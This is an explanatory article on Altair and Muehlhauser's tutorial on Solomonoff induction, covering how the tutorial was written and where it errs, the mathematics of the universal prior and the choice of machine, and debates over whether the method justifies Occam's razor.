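# "An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction": the tutorial, the mathematics behind it and the objections

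## What is the tutorial, and how does it teach the idea?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next piece of data in a sequence. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight at the start. It then revises these weights as evidence comes in, using Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented the method in the 1960s. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, credit him with some of the founding ideas of algorithmic information theory, which studies how short a program can be and still print a given string of data.

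*An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* is a tutorial by Alex Altair and Luke Muehlhauser. It appeared in July 2012 on LessWrong, a community website about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It assumes almost no mathematics, whereas most writing on the method assumes a fair amount.

### From draft to finished text

Muehlhauser began the tutorial and, in December 2011, posted it unfinished as *Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* (2011), asking, "Who wants to be a hero and finish this thing?" He was rewriting two tutorials by the computer scientist Shane Legg, from 2004 and 2008, for a wider audience. He referred readers who already knew the subject to Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). His draft covered the background, but the half about the method was still unwritten. The last five headings had only notes to himself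 under them, such as "[explain the result: Solomonoff Induction]".

Muehlhauser had other work, because around that time he became executive director of the Singularity Institute, a Berkeley research group concerned with advanced AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. He had started there as an intern, as he recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. Altair, who finished the tutorial, was a visiting fellow there, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that the group had hired him as a full-time research fellow to put its work on "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" on a more rigorous mathematical footing. His interest in AI shows early in the tutorial, where he remarks that anyone who had an algorithm for truth could program it into a computer and have an artificial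 intelligence.

### The argument in its own order

An algorithm is a procedure defined precisely enough for a machine to follow from input to output in a finite number of steps. Altair and Muehlhauser give the example of finding the largest number in a list by looking at each item in turn and remembering the largest so far. On the list 21, 18, 4, 19, 55, 12, 30, this takes 13 steps to find 55. They contrast it with the scientific method taught in school, in which one observes something, forms a hypothesis that explains it, tests the hypothesis, and keeps or replaces it. This method is not an algorithm, because nobody has defined "explain" or "confirm" precisely enough for a machine, and it has no instruction for handling a neutral result. In the rest of the tutorial, they try to make the method precise.

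The algorithm has to perform induction, which means inferring the causes of some observations in order to predict later ones. In the tutorial's example, a parent comes home to find a chair against the fridge and fewer cookies in the jar on top. The daughter may have climbed up, a very short thief may have broken in, or the parent may have eaten the cookies while sleepwalking. The parent would normally use past experience to judge which explanation is most likely, but a parent who had lost all memory would need another guide. For this the tutorial introduces Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of the hypotheses that fit the data.

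In the tutorial's second example, which is cleaner, a computer prints 1, 3, 5, 7. If these are the odd numbers, the next is 9. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives 1, 3, 5, 7, because the long product is zero when n is 1, 2, 3 or 4. At n = 5 the product is 24, so the next number is 33. Multiplying the product by other constants gives infinitely many more formulas that fit the first four numbers. Nearly everyone picks 9, though the data alone give no reason to.

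The tutorial next explains two terms from probability that the rest of it depends on. A prior is the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing any data. Bayes' theorem revises the prior by multiplying it by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then dividing by the overall probability of the evidence. The tutorial gives the example of a soldier in a trench who is 85% sure that the one remaining enemy is an ordinary infantryman and 15% sure that he is a sniper. When a bullet from 400 yards glances off his helmet, the soldier raises the probability of a sniper to 60%. After a second bullet does the same, he raises it to 98%.

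These figures are not quite consistent. This is easiest to check using odds, because each piece of evidence multiplies the old odds by a "Bayes factor", which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Going from 15:85 to 60:40 takes a factor of 8.5, but going from 60:40 to 98:2 takes a factor of about 33, for what looks like the same evidence. Two hits at 8.5 each would leave the soldier at about 93%. To reach 98% with equal factors, each hit would have to count for nearly 17, and the first alone would take him to 75%. One reader pointed out the mismatch in the comments. Another defended the figures by arguing that two hits in a row are much rarer than one, which is true, but multiplying by the factor twice already accounts for that. If anything, the second hit should count for less, since an ordinary soldier who has hit the helmet once is probably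 a good shot.

The tutorial makes a plainer mistake a little further on, where it swaps the two priors and gives the sniper the 85%. The same swap appears in Muehlhauser's draft, so both authors missed it, as did the three other people Altair thanks for reading the text. Neither error affects the lesson that strong evidence can overturn a confident prior, but they will puzzle a reader who tries to learn Bayes' theorem by reproducing the numbers.

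The soldier had a prior from knowing that snipers are rare. Altair and Muehlhauser use "the problem of priors" for the question of what an ideal reasoner should believe before it has seen anything. The usual answer is to spread probability evenly over the hypotheses, but that doesn't account for the intuition about 9 and 33. They want a single prior that everyone can accept in every situation, partly because people can otherwise pick whichever prior supports what they hope to prove.

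Altair wrote the text from this point on. He first represents all data in binary, as strings of 0s and 1s (bits). Computers already store pictures and films this way. Altair extends the point to experience, arguing that a nerve cell either fires or does not. One reader objected that the time between two firings can vary continuously, which a simple record of 0s and 1s would miss. Altair goes further and says that a binary record of every particle in the daughter's body, over her whole life, "really is your daughter". The method doesn't need this metaphysical claim, because prediction requires only that the observations can be written in bits.

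Hypotheses get the same treatment. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine. In the version Altair uses, the machine has three tapes of bits, for input, working and output, and a finite set of fixed rules. Each rule looks at the current bits on the input and work tapes, tells the machine what to write and which tape to move, and names the rule to apply next. Every attempt so far to make the notion of "algorithm" precise has turned out to describe nothing that such machines cannot do. (Altair misdefines one term here. A system is "Turing complete" if it is at least as powerful as a Turing machine, and he writes "at most".)

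Turing also proved that a single machine can imitate all the others. This universal machine reads a prefix that describes the machine to imitate, followed by that machine's input, and produces the output that machine would produce. Altair calls the prefix a compiler. If the compiler for a machine that squares numbers is 1011000, then the universal machine computes 42 squared when given 1011000101010, because 42 in binary is 101010. To square 43, only the last part changes, to 101011.

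This small example contains the tutorial's main idea. If any algorithm can run on the universal machine as a string of bits, then a list of all strings of bits is a list of all algorithms. If some algorithm produced the data, the list contains every possible explanation, including the ones nobody would have thought of. In principle, one could run each string and keep only those whose output matches the data. This is impossible in practice because the list is infinite and some programs run forever. No general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem.

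Many programs will match the observations, and Altair ranks them by imagining that someone wrote each one by flipping a coin for every bit. A given string of 8 bits then has probability 1/256, and every further bit halves that probability. A program of n bits therefore has weight 2^-n, which is the universal prior the tutorial was looking for. Altair lists three hypothetical matching programs, of 8, 25 and 34 bits. The shortest starts with about 131,000 times the weight of the second and 67 million times that of the third. He keeps the longer programs on the list because the next observation may rule out the shortest.

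Altair then returns to the schoolbook scientific method and goes through it line by line. The observation is a binary sequence, and the hypotheses are all the inputs, or programs, that make the universal machine reproduce it. One tests them by waiting for more data and checking which programs still match, then accepts each of those in proportion to its weight. "There's no place for a scientist to be biased," he writes. The mapping is neat, but it narrows the meaning of "experiment", because working scientists intervene in the world to find things out, whereas this procedure only uses whatever data arrives. The last two parts cover ways to approximate the method and "unresolved details": which universal machine to use, what happens if no program can generate the truth, and whether bits can represent the universe.

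### How much the two versions promise

Muehlhauser's draft opened by claiming that "there is an exact recipe for finding truth", discovered in the 1960s, and that the only problem was a lack of time to follow it. Readers objected. One pointed out that no theorem can show that the method finds truth in our world, since nobody knows our world's underlying mathematics; the theorems compare the method with other methods of prediction. The same reader warned that presenting an open subject as closed takes away an audience's sense of wonder. Another insisted on distinguishing a calculation that takes very long, like solving chess, from one that no computer could ever complete. A third suggested "a best recipe for finding truth from uncertainty" instead.

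The finished text is at first more modest than the draft. It calls Solomonoff induction "the closest thing we've found so far to a recipe for finding truth", and Altair adds that it is an "induction machine" rather than a device that answers true or false. But the revision is uneven, and three paragraphs later the draft's phrase "the exact recipe for finding truth" remains. The introduction still presents a shortage of time as the obstacle, and the text explains only much later that no computer could complete the procedure. By the end, Altair is confident again, saying that statisticians now know how to find exact probabilities "in all situations" and that philosophers who wondered how to justify induction have an answer. Both claims go well beyond what the preceding pages establish.

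### Teaching without equations

Altair promises only qualitative descriptions, and he removed the formula for Bayes' theorem that Muehlhauser had written into the draft. This lets a reader who has never heard of a Turing machine follow the whole argument, from cookies to coin flips, and see the reason for each step. Binary puts all data in the same form, the universal machine ensures that no hypothesis is left out, and the coin flips give short programs more weight. Explanations that start from the definitions tend to obscure these reasons.

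Readers' questions exposed gaps in the explanation. One reader tried to add up the weights. There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits and, in general, 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^-n. Every length therefore contributes a total of 1, and the sum over all lengths is infinite, which is impossible for probabilities. A one-line reply explained that no program on the list may be the beginning of another. That rule excludes enough programs to keep the total finite. Altair mentions that his weights do not add up to 1 but doesn't explain that the scheme would fail without the rule. The squaring example has a related gap, because nothing in it marks where the compiler ends and the number begins. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a later account that includes the equations, deals with this by putting each description's length at its start.

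A bigger omission is that Altair explains how to weigh the surviving programs but never shows how to predict with them. To predict the next bit, one compares the combined weight of the survivors that print 1 next with the combined weight of those that print 0. Without this step, the tutorial gives the impression that Solomonoff induction is a method for finding the true explanation, although its mathematical guarantees concern prediction.

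The everyday examples can mislead too. Altair says that the list of all programs includes the hypothesis that the daughter ate the cookies. Strictly, a program on that list has to output the parent's entire stream of observations, bit for bit. "The daughter did it" is a feature that a vast number of such programs share, and nobody has ever written one out. A reader who wanted to see what a hypothesis looks like asked for the bit string for F = ma, Newton's second law. One reply spelled out the four characters in the standard computer code for text, which gives 32 bits that encode the law's name but none of its content. A more serious reply explained that the law could only be one subroutine inside a program that also specified the objects, their masses and the forces on them.

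### Reception

Most readers liked the tutorial. One called it "a model of clarity and good writing", and another said that treating hypotheses as bit strings had helped them see why the founders of quantum mechanics found their own theory so hard to accept. A third wrote, "Great! Now redo it with equations included". When a reader complained that Bayes' theorem disappears in the second half, Altair replied that it was there because Muehlhauser had written that part first, and that he would probably have left it out. He later added a short follow-up on how the theorem and Solomonoff induction fit together.

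Later LessWrong posts by other writers link to the tutorial. They include a 2021 guide to Garrabrant induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and a 2022 introduction to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) is a slower treatment, which LessWrong lists as a 65-minute read. One of its two speakers already knows what "computable" means and remembers the formula for Bayes' rule, which is more background than Altair's tutorial requires.

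## How does Solomonoff induction work when the mathematics is written out?

The tutorial gives the reader a list of programs that match the data, each with weight 2^-n. To predict the next bit, one still has to add up these weights so that the total is finite, and then turn the total into a probability.

### The universal prior

The standard account uses a slightly restricted Turing machine, which theorists call "monotone". It reads its input from left to right, one bit at a time, and writes its output in the same way, never going back to erase anything. Let U be a universal machine of this kind, x the data so far, and |p| the length of a program p in bits. A program p is minimal for x if it makes U print something that begins with x, and no shorter initial piece of p does so. The universal prior gives x the probability

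M(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, summed over all minimal programs p for x.

If someone fed U an endless series of coin flips, M(x) would be the probability that its output began with x. The probability that the next bit is b is then

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x),

where xb means x followed by b.

"Minimal" means that no program in the sum may be the beginning of another. Otherwise, a program that reads only 8 bits and prints x would be counted again with every possible string of junk added to the end. The rule also keeps the total at or below 1, because no series of coin flips can start with two different programs unless one is the beginning of the other, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1.

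The predictions for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit. Such a program contributes to M(x) but to neither M(x0) nor M(x1). This makes M a semimeasure rather than an ordinary probability measure. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares the missing probability to the chance that the universe ends at that moment. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds such readings strained, because if bits can encode anything, they can also encode the end of the universe. He regards the semimeasure mainly as a technical device. Solomonoff rescaled the two predictions so that they add up to 1, but the result is harder to approximate.

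M(x) is lower semicomputable. One can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add 2^-|p| to the estimate whenever a new minimal program p prints x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is.

### A small case

Suppose that only three programs fit the data so far.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of the total | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
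| A | 8 bits | 16/4096 | 16/21 | 1 |
| B | 10 bits | 4/4096 | 4/21 | 0 |
| C | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1/21 | 0 |

The weights are in the ratio 16:4:1, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 16/21, or about 76%. If the next bit is 0 instead, it rules out A. B and C keep their weights of 4 and 1, which now total 5, so the probability of B rises from 4/21, or about 19%, to 4/5, or 80%. Someone who had kept only the shortest program, A, would have been certain of a 1 and would now have no hypothesis left.

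The same example shows how the probabilities in a semimeasure can sum to less than 1. If C had printed no further output instead of a 0, the probabilities would have been 16/21 for a 1 and 4/21 for a 0, with 1/21 unassigned. A real calculation would involve infinitely many programs, but the arithmetic would be the same.

### What happened to Bayes' theorem?

Kilobug, a reader, complained that Bayes' theorem disappears from the second half of *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*. The soldier in the trench needed the theorem because a hit on the helmet was more likely under one hypothesis than the other, but a program either reproduces the data or fails. Kilobug saw no updating in this, and no room for a hypothesis such as "this coin lands heads 75% of the time".

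Altair agreed that programs either match or don't, but he replied that updating happens "when you renormalize after eliminating hypotheses". His follow-up post spells this out. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' theorem is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / Σ P(E | Hi) P(Hi),

where the sum covers every hypothesis. If H is a program, then P(E | H) is 1 when its output begins with E and 0 when it doesn't. The failures vanish from the sum, and each survivor's probability is its own weight divided by the total weight of the survivors. This is how A got its 16/21. Elimination is therefore Bayesian updating in which every likelihood is 0 or 1. The argument works for any prior over programs, so it shows that the method is consistent with Bayes' theorem but gives no reason to prefer weights of 2^-n.

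The coin is harder to handle. One reader suggested giving 75% to "always heads" and 25% to "always tails", but another pointed out that a run such as HHTHTHH rules out both. A third reply sketched the correct answer: replace the random hypothesis with a large family of deterministic programs, each containing one possible sequence of random bits.

To see how this works, take a program whose first c bits tell U to read two more bits for every toss, printing tails if both are 1 and heads otherwise. There are three ways to get heads and one way to get tails. For the seven tosses HHTHTHH, U reads 14 extra bits, which can take 16,384 different values. Of these, 3^5 = 243 print the right record. Each of those 243 programs is c + 14 bits long, so together they have weight

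243 × 2^-(c+14) = 2^-c × (3/4)^5 × (1/4)^2.

The second factor in this product equals the probability of the record if the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The family as a whole therefore behaves like a single probabilistic hypothesis with prior weight 2^-c. Three quarters of the family's remaining weight belongs to programs that print heads next.

A fair coin would produce the same record with probability 1/128, so the seven tosses favour the biased coin by a factor of 1.9. If the biased coin's description is one bit longer than the fair coin's, the two hypotheses are almost equally probable after the tosses.

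One can group all the programs in M in the same way. In the usual construction, every program for U begins with a description d of some machine, and the rest is that machine's input. Collecting the programs by description gives

M(x) = Σ 2^-|d| ν_d(x),

where ν_d(x) is the probability that machine d, fed with coin flips, prints something beginning with x. These ν_d are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. M is therefore a weighted average, or "mixture", of every probabilistic hypothesis of that kind, including the biased coin. Sterkenburg states the equivalence in both directions: every universal machine yields such a mixture, and every mixture with computable weights comes from some universal machine. The second direction becomes important when one asks which machine to use.

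### What the method guarantees

The main guarantee uses log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. In the small case above, the loss would have been 0.39 bits for a 1 and 2.07 bits for a 0. The loss on a whole sequence is the sum of the individual losses. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, and the product of M's successive predictions is M(x), so M's total loss on x is −log2 M(x).

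Now take any rival predictor ν that has weight 2^-k in the mixture. Since M(x) is a sum of positive terms, one of which is 2^-k ν(x), it must be at least as large as that term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 ν(x) + k.

No such rival can beat M by more than k bits in total. The proof requires no assumption about where the data came from and holds for every sequence of any length.

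If k is 100 and the data are a million bits long, the rival's average advantage is at most 0.0001 bits per prediction. If the rival is perfect, giving probability 1 to every bit that occurs, M falls at least one bit further behind each time it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

But the theorem doesn't determine when those 100 failures occur. They could be the first 100 predictions, with M doing no better than a coin flip throughout. M could also incur the whole 100-bit loss at once by giving probability 2^-100 to something that then happens. A bound of 100 bits is therefore almost no help in deciding whether to trust the fifth prediction, or the fiftieth. The guarantee is also relative to M's rivals, so M can do badly on a sequence that they all predict badly.

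A stronger result holds if the data come from a lower semicomputable probability measure, meaning a source that never stops producing output. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves that the expected gaps between M's predictions and the true probabilities then add up to a finite total over the infinite future, at most minus the logarithm of the true source's weight. The total can be finite only if the gaps shrink towards zero, so M's predictions for the biased coin settle at 75% heads, though again nobody can say in advance how soon.

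### Changing the machine

Both guarantees depend on k, which depends on the universal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the example of a machine that prints only zeros. This machine loses nothing on a string of zeros, while M loses something because it also assigns probability to other strings. M's loss is at most the length of the shortest prefix that makes U imitate the zero-printing machine. That prefix might be 5 bits long on one universal machine and 5,000 bits long on another.

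The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, the length of its shortest program, differs by at most c between them. The proof takes two lines:

- Some fixed prefix makes U imitate V, so putting it in front of V's shortest program for a string gives a program for U that is longer only by the length of the prefix.
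- The same argument with U and V swapped covers the other direction, and c is the length of the longer prefix.

Altair relies on this theorem at the end of the tutorial, where he discusses the choice of machine. He writes that the effect of this choice is "generally agreed not to be a concern", because c stays fixed while the data grow.

The constant is fixed, but it can be large enough to outweigh the evidence in a small data set. With c = 100, a hypothesis can have 2^100 (about 10^30) times as much prior weight on one machine as on another. The odds between two hypotheses can shift by a factor of as much as 2^200, if one gets 100 bits shorter and the other 100 bits longer. Evidence can undo this shift. The odds double each time a result occurs that had probability 1 under one hypothesis and 1/2 under the other, so each such result is one bit of evidence. A video camera can supply hundreds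 of bits in a fraction of a second, but a medical trial that records only whether each of 40 patients recovered supplies 40 in all. A hypothesis that correctly predicted every patient's outcome with certainty would gain a factor of only 2^40 over random guessing, and the choice of machine could outweigh that many times over.

One commenter on the tutorial raised a deeper difficulty by asking whether the compiler's length has any limit when someone else may choose the second machine. The length is fixed once both machines are chosen, but it has no limit across all choices of the second machine. For example, a designer can build a machine W from any universal machine U. If the first input bit is 0, W prints a sequence the designer has chosen. If the first bit is 1, W behaves like U on the remaining bits. W is universal, and every program for U works on it with one extra bit at the front, yet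 the chosen sequence now has a program of length 1 and at least half of the prior probability.

The designer can make that sequence match all the data so far and then continue in any computable way. So for any finite record, some universal machine assigns a probability close to 1 to the next bit being 1, and another does the same for 0. The invariance theorem and the full guarantee about long-run loss apply to both. The commenter feared that the method might then amount to little more than choosing a favourite prior that rules nothing out and updating it.

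A reply in the same thread proposed choosing the machine with the shortest program for simulating itself. This doesn't help, because any designer can reserve a one-bit instruction meaning "imitate this machine", and many machines would then tie.

A better defence is that nobody would use a machine like W in good faith, and that simple, familiar machines can imitate one another with prefixes of a few hundred bits. This reduces the problem for anyone with a lot of data, but a few hundred bits still outweigh the evidence from the medical trial. The defence also needs a standard for which machines are simple, and measuring simplicity by program length would require choosing a machine first.

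Ian Televan, commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, raised a similar worry with a counting argument. There are only as many programs of a given length as there are strings of that length, so no machine can give every string a short program. He imagined an ideal compiler in which every string of bits is a valid program and no two programs print the same thing. Such a compiler only pairs programs with outputs, so all the interesting decisions are about which program to pair with which output. It would not be universal, because a universal machine has to include duplicates and programs that print nothing. His counting argument still holds, though, because every machine favours some strings over others, and choosing a machine means choosing which strings to favour.

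Sterkenburg treats the choice of machine as an open problem, widely seen as "a main challenge" for the theory. It is a challenge because, by the equivalence with mixtures, choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the weights on all the hypotheses, which is the problem of priors that the tutorial set out to solve. He also points out that the complexities per bit given by any two fixed machines converge as the sequence grows, although for a fixed sequence one can choose machines whose complexities differ by as much as one likes.

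When the data come from a computable probability measure, predictors based on two different machines both converge on the true probabilities with probability 1, so their predictions also converge with each other. But Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of these predictors, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Altair's remark is therefore defensible as a claim about the very long run when the data come from a computable source. It is wrong as a report of what experts agree on, and misleading for small amounts of data.

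### Averaging over all the machines

If no machine deserves to be chosen, one might hope to use them all. Young, a researcher at the University of Auckland, defines a predictor that does something like this, published in August 2026. It puts a "hyperprior" H, a set of starting weights, on the universal machines themselves, and then averages their predictions:

P_H(x) = Σ H(Ui) M_Ui(x),

where M_Ui is the universal prior that belongs to machine Ui.

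Averaging over universal machines still requires a choice, because infinitely many machines cannot all have the same positive weight and someone has to decide which get more. Young also proves that hierarchical predictors and ordinary Solomonoff predictors form the same class. An average of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture, so every hierarchical predictor makes the same predictions on a single sequence as ordinary Solomonoff induction on some universal machine, and every ordinary Solomonoff predictor can be written as a hierarchical one. Young acknowledges that the method depends on its hyperprior "in the same way that SolInd depends on the choice of UTM" (Solomonoff induction and the universal Turing machine).

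Young instead wanted to describe learning from a collection of separate sequences, such as the documents used to train a language model. Ordinary Solomonoff induction handles a single sequence, and joining the documents end to end can introduce patterns that come only from their order. The hierarchical version uses each document to revise the weights on the machines. Its total excess loss over the true source is at most minus the logarithm of that source's weight in the hyperprior. If that bound is 100 bits, the average excess over 1,000 documents is at most a tenth of a bit per document. The initial choice of weights matters less as the number of documents grows, just as the choice of machine matters less over one long sequence. But the hyperprior can dominate the predictions when there are only a few documents, as a badly chosen machine can.

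## How is it used as a formal Occam's razor, and does it justify the razor?

Most people who cite Solomonoff induction on LessWrong want to know which of two explanations is simpler, not to predict a string of bits. The weights of 2^-n seem to offer a numerical way to compare them. If one explanation needs a program ten bits longer than another's, it starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability.

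### Witches and rainbows

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and started LessWrong, popularised this use in his 2007 essay "Occam's Razor". The essay discusses the novelist Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Yudkowsky replies that this is short in English only because the listener already has the idea of a person with wishes, grudges and powers, which a program would have to spell out. He adds that the accusation doesn't shorten the rest of the message. If the data are 0101010101, then "a witch made it come out as 0101010101" still has to include them in full, because she could have produced any other string just as easily, whereas "print 01 five times" replaces them.

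When someone repeated the witch line in the comments on the tutorial, another reader objected that a human can follow instructions and so counts as a universal machine. On that machine, the English sentence is the program, and witches are simple. A third reader answered that one should then add the length of a description of a human, which contains most of the complexity of "witch". That is fair, but it assumes that description lengths should be measured on some simpler machine. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai asks whether this free choice of machine means complexity is subjective.

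Yudkowsky's dialogue tests the idea on rainbows. Blaine, the enthusiast, says diffraction is a better explanation than Jehovah because a few lines of code can simulate light passing through a raindrop, while a mind with anger, memory and plans would take an enormous program. Ashley, the sceptic, replies that Abraham Lincoln had a hundred trillion synapses, yet nobody looks for simple mechanical rules behind the deeds that history credits to him. Once a program can model people, it can model one more humanlike mind with little extra code. Blaine concedes most of this and keeps only the claim that diffraction is a short program.

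The concession also weakens the case against the witch, because a program that already produces a street full of neighbours needs few extra bits for one more. Yudkowsky can still argue that witchcraft doesn't compress the data and that magic would need its own rules on top of physics. One commenter on the tutorial, an atheist, went further and argued that nobody knows the length of the shortest program for physics or for a god. If people could build a godlike AI inside this universe, the commenter reasoned, the shortest program for a god might be no longer than the one for the universe.

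A LessWrong user called gjm, commenting on the dialogue, proposed a more careful rule. If two explanations cover the same observations, and we can credibly judge which would have the shorter program once both were made as short as possible, we should prefer that one. Often nobody can judge this, and even when the answer looks clear, there may be a shorter program that nobody has found. gjm calls the rule "a very promising heuristic rather than a definitely known truth", because similar rules have worked well so far, and finds some of Yudkowsky's stronger claims overblown. The rainbow exchange supports gjm's view, since a single question about what code a program could reuse undermined Blaine's confident verdict.

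### Many worlds

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction, which can combine several possible outcomes, but anyone who measures the particle sees only one. Collapse theories add a rule that removes the other outcomes. The many-worlds interpretation has no such rule, so every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe.

Critics say that Occam's razor forbids so many unseen worlds. Blaine answers that program length measures lines of code, not memory or running time, and that collapse adds a line. The dialogue compares the critics to people who once argued that hazy patches in the sky could not be galaxies, because that would multiply the number of stars. A theory of galaxies is not penalized for each star separately, because one adds up the probabilities of all the arrangements that would look like the same patch.

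Leaving running time out of the measure of simplicity is a choice, and an alternative called Levin search adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the running time. If, as Blaine assumes, ordinary computers have no fast way to simulate quantum ones, then simulating a million quantum bits could take about 2^1,000,000 steps, for a penalty of a million bits. Blaine rejects the penalty because it would make quantum mechanics almost impossible to believe under any interpretation, including collapse. The argument is reasonable, but it uses what physicists have learned about the world to decide what should count as simple.

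A commenter on the tutorial raised a different objection, that Solomonoff induction never considers many-worlds. A program counts only if its output begins with the observed data, but a bare many-worlds program computes every outcome, while the physicist's notebook records only one. The requirement is essential because, if the data could appear anywhere in the output, a short program that printed every string in turn would explain everything.

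But a many-worlds program can meet the requirement by adding a selector that picks out one branch. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that a full hypothesis has to describe both the universe and the observer's place in it, which in a branching universe includes a branch. Suppose a physicist makes 1,000 measurements, each with two equally likely results. Both the many-worlds program and the collapse program need the laws and 1,000 bits, which specify the branch in the first and the random results in the second. The many-worlds program also needs a rule for following one branch, and the collapse program needs a rule for collapse. These rules do nearly the same job, because each has to pick outcomes with the right probabilities and continue from there. Nobody has written either program, so nobody knows which is shorter.

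Yudkowsky is therefore right that the number of unseen worlds does not add to a hypothesis's complexity, and the commenter is right that the equations alone are not yet a hypothesis, but neither point decides between the two readings. The commenter came close to saying this by remarking that if two programs print the same output, their labels make no difference to the predictions.

### Is my mind all there is?

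Another commenter tried to refute Solomonoff induction by arguing that it leads to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. The commenter reasoned that a mind on its own must be simpler than the same mind plus a universe full of other minds, so the prior would favour solipsism too heavily for any reasonable amount of evidence to overcome.

A part can need a longer program than the whole. A program that prints every possible book is very short, but one that prints only *Hamlet* has to contain more or less the whole play. Similarly, a few simple laws might generate a universe, while a program for one mind without the universe would have to list everything the mind had learned from it.

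Rough guesses suggest how large the difference could be. A commenter on the tutorial had estimated that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, would take about 27,000 bits in the software package Mathematica and perhaps fifty times that, or 1.35 million bits, on a bare universal machine. That estimate doesn't cover gravity, which the Standard Model leaves out. The dialogue puts the inborn wiring of a brain at 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, and an adult's synapses at a million gigabytes.

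The solipsist is right that a program that simulates the universe needs extra bits to locate the person whose observations it must print. Picking out one atom among the 10^80 or so in the visible universe takes about 266 bits. A rule for finding a brain and reading its inputs would take more, but it would need hundreds of millions of bits to make up the difference in length between the two programs. Both views need bits to specify the accidents of history that affect the person's experience.

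A solipsist could also accept the whole program and say that it describes only a dream. Solomonoff induction can't rule this out, because the predictions would be the same. If the estimates are even roughly right, the best way to predict one's experience is to compute a great deal besides oneself, but that doesn't settle whether the rest exists.

### Arguments that the razor is justified

Both disputes rested on the assumption that shorter programs deserve more weight. A commenter on the tutorial quoted Shane Legg's argument that this is a mathematical necessity and that "you can only violate Occam's razor locally." Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a positive probability. At most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more, or the total would exceed 1. At most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more, and so on for any threshold. So if one lists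 the hypotheses from simplest to most complex, their probabilities must eventually fall towards zero.

The proof is sound, but "locally" can include every hypothesis anyone will ever consider. For example, a prior could rise with every added bit up to programs of a million bits and fall only after that. Legg says that any measure of complexity will do if it puts the hypotheses in a list. This is more of a weakness than a strength, because the theorem would also apply if hypotheses were ranked by the length of their English descriptions, which would put the witch hypothesis near the top. Yudkowsky's dialogue contains the same argument, and Ashley objects that it never uses program length. Blaine replies only that thinking about Solomonoff induction inspired the argument. A reader complained that Ashley deserved a better answer.

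The tutorial's coin-flip argument does single out program length. Altair calls the coin "a most unbiased way" to produce the true program, but this assumes that the flips produce the program rather than the data. If they produced the data directly, every string of a given length would be equally likely, and the past would give no clue to the future. Both approaches can be called unbiased, yet they lead to opposite conclusions, so lack of bias is not a reason to choose one over the other.

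One reply in the comments showed that simple behaviour can be favoured without giving long programs less weight. It used a toy language with two commands, "add 1 to x" and "return x", which allows four two-line programs. One never returns anything, one returns x + 1, and two return x because the machine ignores whatever follows the first "return". All four programs have the same length, but the simplest behaviour, returning x, comes up twice as often as returning x + 1, because a short program still works with junk after it. This argument instead assumes that all texts of a given length in some chosen language are equally likely.

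*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* applies this reasoning to the whole world. It assumes that some program computes our history and that, since we don't know which, we may treat its code as random. If programs are grouped by machine and each machine is read as a set of physical laws, drawing a random program gives the same result as first drawing a set of laws, with short descriptions favoured, and then letting those laws produce a history. Occam's razor follows, though a set of laws can also gain weight by having a huge number of long descriptions.

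This is the most satisfying of the arguments, because it explains why simple laws would be common without assuming simplicity at the start. But it assumes that our world's program was drawn at random, for which we have no evidence, and its answer depends on the machine that runs the code. The FAQ at the end of the *Technical Introduction* describes the random-program picture as probably just a useful model, and leaves open whether the universe is discrete and computed at all.

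### Sterkenburg's objection

One of Altair's readers thought that all such arguments looked like wishful thinking and suggested a better one, that we should use the universal prior because it limits our prediction errors, whether or not simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg objected to this kind of argument in a 2016 paper on Solomonoff prediction and Occam's razor, and again in 2026. He argues that the limit on errors comes from giving every hypothesis some positive weight, not from giving the short ones more.

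If we swap the weights of a hypothesis with a 10-bit description and one with a 100-bit description, the new predictor can lose up to 100 bits relative to the first and 10 bits relative to the second, instead of 10 and 100. Both guarantees still hold, and the predictor still converges on whichever hypothesis is true. Reshuffling the weights of a billion hypotheses would have the same result.

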